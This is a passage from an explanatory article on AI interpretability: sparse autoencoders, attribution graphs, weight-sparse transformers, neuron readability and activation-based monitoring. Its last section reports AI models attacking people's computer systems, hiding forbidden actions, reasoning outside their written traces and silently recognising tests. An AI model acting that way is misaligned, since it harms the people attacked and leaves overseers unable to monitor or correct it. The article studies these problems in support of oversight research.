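The program also chooses the dictionary, and because its training objective rewards short descriptions, it can add features that don't match the network's own parts. If A and B often occur together, for example, the program can add a direction for the pair. The vector (0.5, 0.87) has length 1, so a single feature of strength 1 can then describe the activations with half the penalty. The dictionary then contains a feature for "A and B" that the network never stored separately.

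### Features that split, absorb one another or disappear

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the use of sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. It lists failures including duplicate features, dead features that never activate, splitting, absorption and features that change from one training run to the next.

Splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. A "dog" feature might become "terrier", "sheepdog" and "guide dog". None of these is wrong, but the number of features depends on the dictionary size someone chose.

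Absorption is more harmful. Suppose a network stores "animal" and "dog" as perpendicular directions, and both are active at strength 1 whenever a text mentions a dog. The penalty for describing such a text with two features is 1 + 1 = 2. If the dictionary's "dog" direction includes the animal part, one feature of strength √2 is enough, and the penalty falls to about 1.41. The feature labelled "animal" then stays at zero for dogs. Someone who checks only the passages where it is active won't notice, because it looks right in all of them.

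Dictionaries also differ between runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. An auditor who relied on one dictionary might miss features that another run would find.

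The names given to features can also be too precise. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an Astral Codex Ten summary for general readers, describes a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God". It might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no logical connection to religion.

The part of an activation x that the dictionary cannot describe is the residual, x − x̂. Researchers test how much this matters by replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction and running the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that this usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate was for one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a decision through a model requires several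 autoencoders.

A common way of reporting the damage made it look small. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 10.0 if researchers set the layer's activations to zero, and 2.4 with the reconstruction. By this measure, the autoencoder has "recovered" 95% of the loss, although a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 is a serious setback for a language model. Leo Gao, the first author of the paper on weight-sparse transformers, agreed with Bushnaq that such percentages are misleadingly high. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agreed with the main point but thought the right curve for converting loss into computing power was hard to find.

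### Feeding the features to a readable classifier

If a language model's features were reliable, developers could use them as inputs to the readable models from earlier sections. Suppose a company wants to flag requests for help with chemical weapons, using two features from a dictionary, "toxic chemicals" and "request for instructions". A linear classifier could add up their weighted strengths, as the bank's additive model adds up contributions, and a decision tree could test whether each feature's strength is above 0.5. With either model, a reviewer could see why the company flagged a message.

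Absorption would be particularly bad for the tree. If a "nerve agents" feature has absorbed "toxic chemicals", a message about nerve agents may fail the first test and reach a leaf that clears it. The linear classifier can compensate by giving "nerve agents" its own weight, but only if the training examples include such messages.

The simplest alternative is a linear probe, which uses the model's activations directly instead of a dictionary of features. In one version, researchers average the activations over texts about a subject and use the result as that subject's direction. A new text gets a high score if its activations point the same way. The probe has a clear advantage because an autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so it can lose information in the residual but can't add any. The features could still help when there are few training examples or when the developer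 needs to interpret the classifier.

Dictionary features have rarely improved accuracy in practice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on these features with ordinary ones on 113 data sets, including conditions where the features might be expected to help, such as scarce or wrongly labelled data. The classifiers built on the features did better on some data sets, but not consistently. Astral Codex Ten draws a similar conclusion about attempts to use feature maps for practical work such as lie detection.

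These results don't rule out using the features for their readability alone. A company might accept a slightly less accurate filter if reviewers could check the reasons for its decisions. But those reasons would be only as accurate as the feature names, and someone would have to test the names on messages where the feature is inactive as well as on those where it is active.

### Attribution graphs

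A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. Attribution graphs add these connections, which makes them the closest equivalent of a path through a decision tree. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*. Each graph explains one output for one prompt, and building it takes four steps:

1. Researchers train a replacement for the model's MLP layers, the layers of ordinary units that alternate with attention. The replacement, a cross-layer transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts what a layer will output instead of reproducing what it received. Its features can contribute to later layers too.
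2. They run the prompt through the original model and record its attention weights. They fix these weights in the replacement model and add error terms for everything that the transcoder gets wrong. On this prompt, the replacement model now gives exactly the original's output.
3. They draw a node for each word of the prompt, each active feature, each error term and each likely output. An edge shows how much one node adds to another.
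4. They remove the nodes and edges that contribute little.

With the attention weights fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of the edges that lead to it:

total for feature t = constant + Σ (activation of node s × weight from s to t)

Like the leaf formulas in an exactly converted network, this sum describes one case and nearby inputs. A different prompt can activate different features and produce different attention weights, so it needs its own graph.

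Anthropic's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gives a well-known example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with the answer, "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features for naming a capital. Both groups feed features that favour "Austin". With made-up numbers, a feature for "say Austin" might receive 3.0 from the Texas features, 2.0 from the features for naming a capital and −0.5 from error terms, for a total of 4.5.

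As with Steerling-8B's residual, the error terms guarantee an exact total, so the graph alone doesn't prove that the original model works this way. To test this, the researchers changed the original model's activations, replacing the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model first identifies the state and then its capital.

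The researchers reported that their method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Someone who asks why a language model gave an answer would usually get no good explanation from this method, whereas a loan applicant can follow every path in the bank's decision tree.

Gao and colleagues identify several problems with explaining large networks through features. The graphs don't fully explain attention, since the method records where the model attends but not why. Later work made progress on this, but explanations of attention are usually still complicated because features also overlap across attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer. Connections between features that would hold for all prompts are noisy. Circuits that another method builds from sparse autoencoder features have thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.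 Any such account may also reflect the researchers' choice of features as well as the model's own mechanism.

### Training networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoid the second network by simplifying the original. After each training step, their program keeps only the largest weights in each table and sets the others to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. A unit with few connections has fewer ways to mix unrelated features.

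The models are small transformers trained on Python code. The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a program, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a subset of the model's parts and connections) that achieves a loss of 0.15 with every other part fixed at its average activation. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

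Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar overall loss. When the researchers removed only the few parts in a circuit, performance on the task dropped severely, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks is simple enough to follow completely. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one unit becomes active for either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
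2. When the text has to end, an attention head in a later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second unit's value to the current position. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

A person can run this by hand, so it is simulatable in the sense of the first section. It is also a real mechanism in a trained network, though a very modest one.

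Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, then checks whether the average is above a limit. The researchers predicted that this method would fail on long lists. Suppose the limit is 0.15. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, correctly indicating a nested list. Two among 40 tokens give 0.05, so the model treats the inner list as an ordinary one. The model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also cause errors in the model by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

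Researchers used the circuit to predict an error that nobody had observed, which is a better test of understanding than a plausible description of a unit. The pneumonia model's curves similarly revealed its mistake about asthma.

The bracket circuit also shows how quickly the work gets harder. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They doubt anyone could have traced this circuit without already knowing the task. They interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day.

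### What sparse training costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Removing more weights makes circuits easier to read but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, because training can select from more possible connections. But Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such models to match the capability of the best dense ones.

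One way around this limitation is to train a sparse model as a guide to an existing dense one. The researchers connected the two with "bridges", simple networks that translate the activations of one into those of the other at each layer. In the sparse model, they changed the channel that records the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with the other kind of mark. A similar change to a channel that predicts colons had a weaker effect. These early results, from four-layer models, show that a feature in the sparse model has a counterpart in the dense one, but they don't show that the whole circuits match.

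A network could also contain readable circuits for selected tasks but be mostly unreadable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore sampled individual weights without choosing a task first. They set each sampled weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for when each weight matters. Weights in one model affected words about speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

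To test a rule, the researchers remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the rule applies. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010 and restoring it under the rule leaves a rise of 0.002, the rule has recovered 80% of the effect. They also restore the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should recover almost nothing. If this recovers 10%, the score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), which is 80%. A weight passes if it scores at least 75% and its rule applies to no more than half of the text, a limit that excludes rules such as "always".

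The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column includes only those that passed reliably across ten more samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Another sparse model (simple stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense version of the story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
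| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, since the sparse story model has more than six times as many reliably readable weights as its dense version. The share of readable weights rises to about a quarter among those with the largest effects. But even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable short rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, so a person could know all of them and still not know what the network computes.

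### Whether neurons were readable all along

Single weights may be too small a unit for dense networks. A neuron, one unit in an MLP layer, combines thousands of weights. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are readable as they are, and that researchers had been wrong to blame superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the earlier view.

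The essay reinterprets the neuron for cats and cars as a detector of V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes suppress it. Cammarata also found that later improvements in network design raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in an image classifier's last layer from almost none to 99–100%, without changing the classifier's size or training data.

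Other neurons may seem to combine unrelated things to someone who hasn't seen how they gradually developed. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Roughly 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

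In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. *I Can See Everything*, an overview of reactions to the essay, warns that this figure is not directly comparable with the 90%, because the models, tools and standards all differ. GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project, allows a closer comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. That is still a large change, though part of it may come from a looser standard for what counts as one meaning.

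Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. In the Hindustan Times report, Nanda also doubts that knowing a neuron's main function guarantees a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when combined with a neuron for socks. Large ensembles have a similar problem, because people can read every tree but can't work out what the trees do together.

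A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the neurons more directly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations to zero for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%, so most neurons contribute little for any given token. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied. Using only that description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. After the neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

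These results are better than a plausible name for a neuron because each tests a prediction, but they still leave a very large number of neurons to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons per token 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss to 2.9% in each. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At a minute per description, reading the descriptions of all the neurons needed for one token in the largest model would take 199 days without a break.

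The comparison also suggests that the 92.2% figure is too favorable, because it leaves out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. The rise of 2.9% is not trivial either. On the previous section's scaling curve for ordinary next-token models, it would correspond roughly to training with 40% less computing power, although that curve comes from different models.

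If Cammarata is right about superposition, researchers can start from the network's own neurons, without relying on a dictionary learned by a second network. But to trace a decision, they still have to find out how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine.

### Anthropic's change of aims

Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of explaining networks completely. The team had tried to break models into interpretable components and describe their interactions, as in the attribution graphs. It now favours work that is likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of detail. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, turning from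 ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that a complete account has been hard to obtain. Others come from how recent models have behaved. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what led a model to do this, and they can't wait for a theory of the whole network.

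Developers are also finding it harder to monitor models by reading the reasoning that many of them write before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, monitors have to inspect them.

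Monitoring a model requires less understanding than tracing how it reaches a decision. A probe may detect that a model is hiding something without showing how the model came to do it. A team can therefore make progress on safety even if it gives up, for now, on the step-by-step explanation that a decision tree provides.

The team has had more success in translating activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One describes a list of activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description. The pair is structured like a sparse autoencoder, but with a paragraph of text in place of a few active features, so nobody has to name the features afterwards.

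The researchers used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers supported this finding with other methods. AI agents with the tool also did better than those without it on a benchmark where agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model.

Such a description is a post-hoc explanation, with the weaknesses described in the first section. Training rewards it for helping to rebuild the activations, and doesn't directly reward it for being true. It also covers the activations at only one point in the network, so it may indicate that the model represents the prompt as a possible test without showing which words led to this or how it changed the answer. According to Lindsey, tools like this are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs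 on its deployed models, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.
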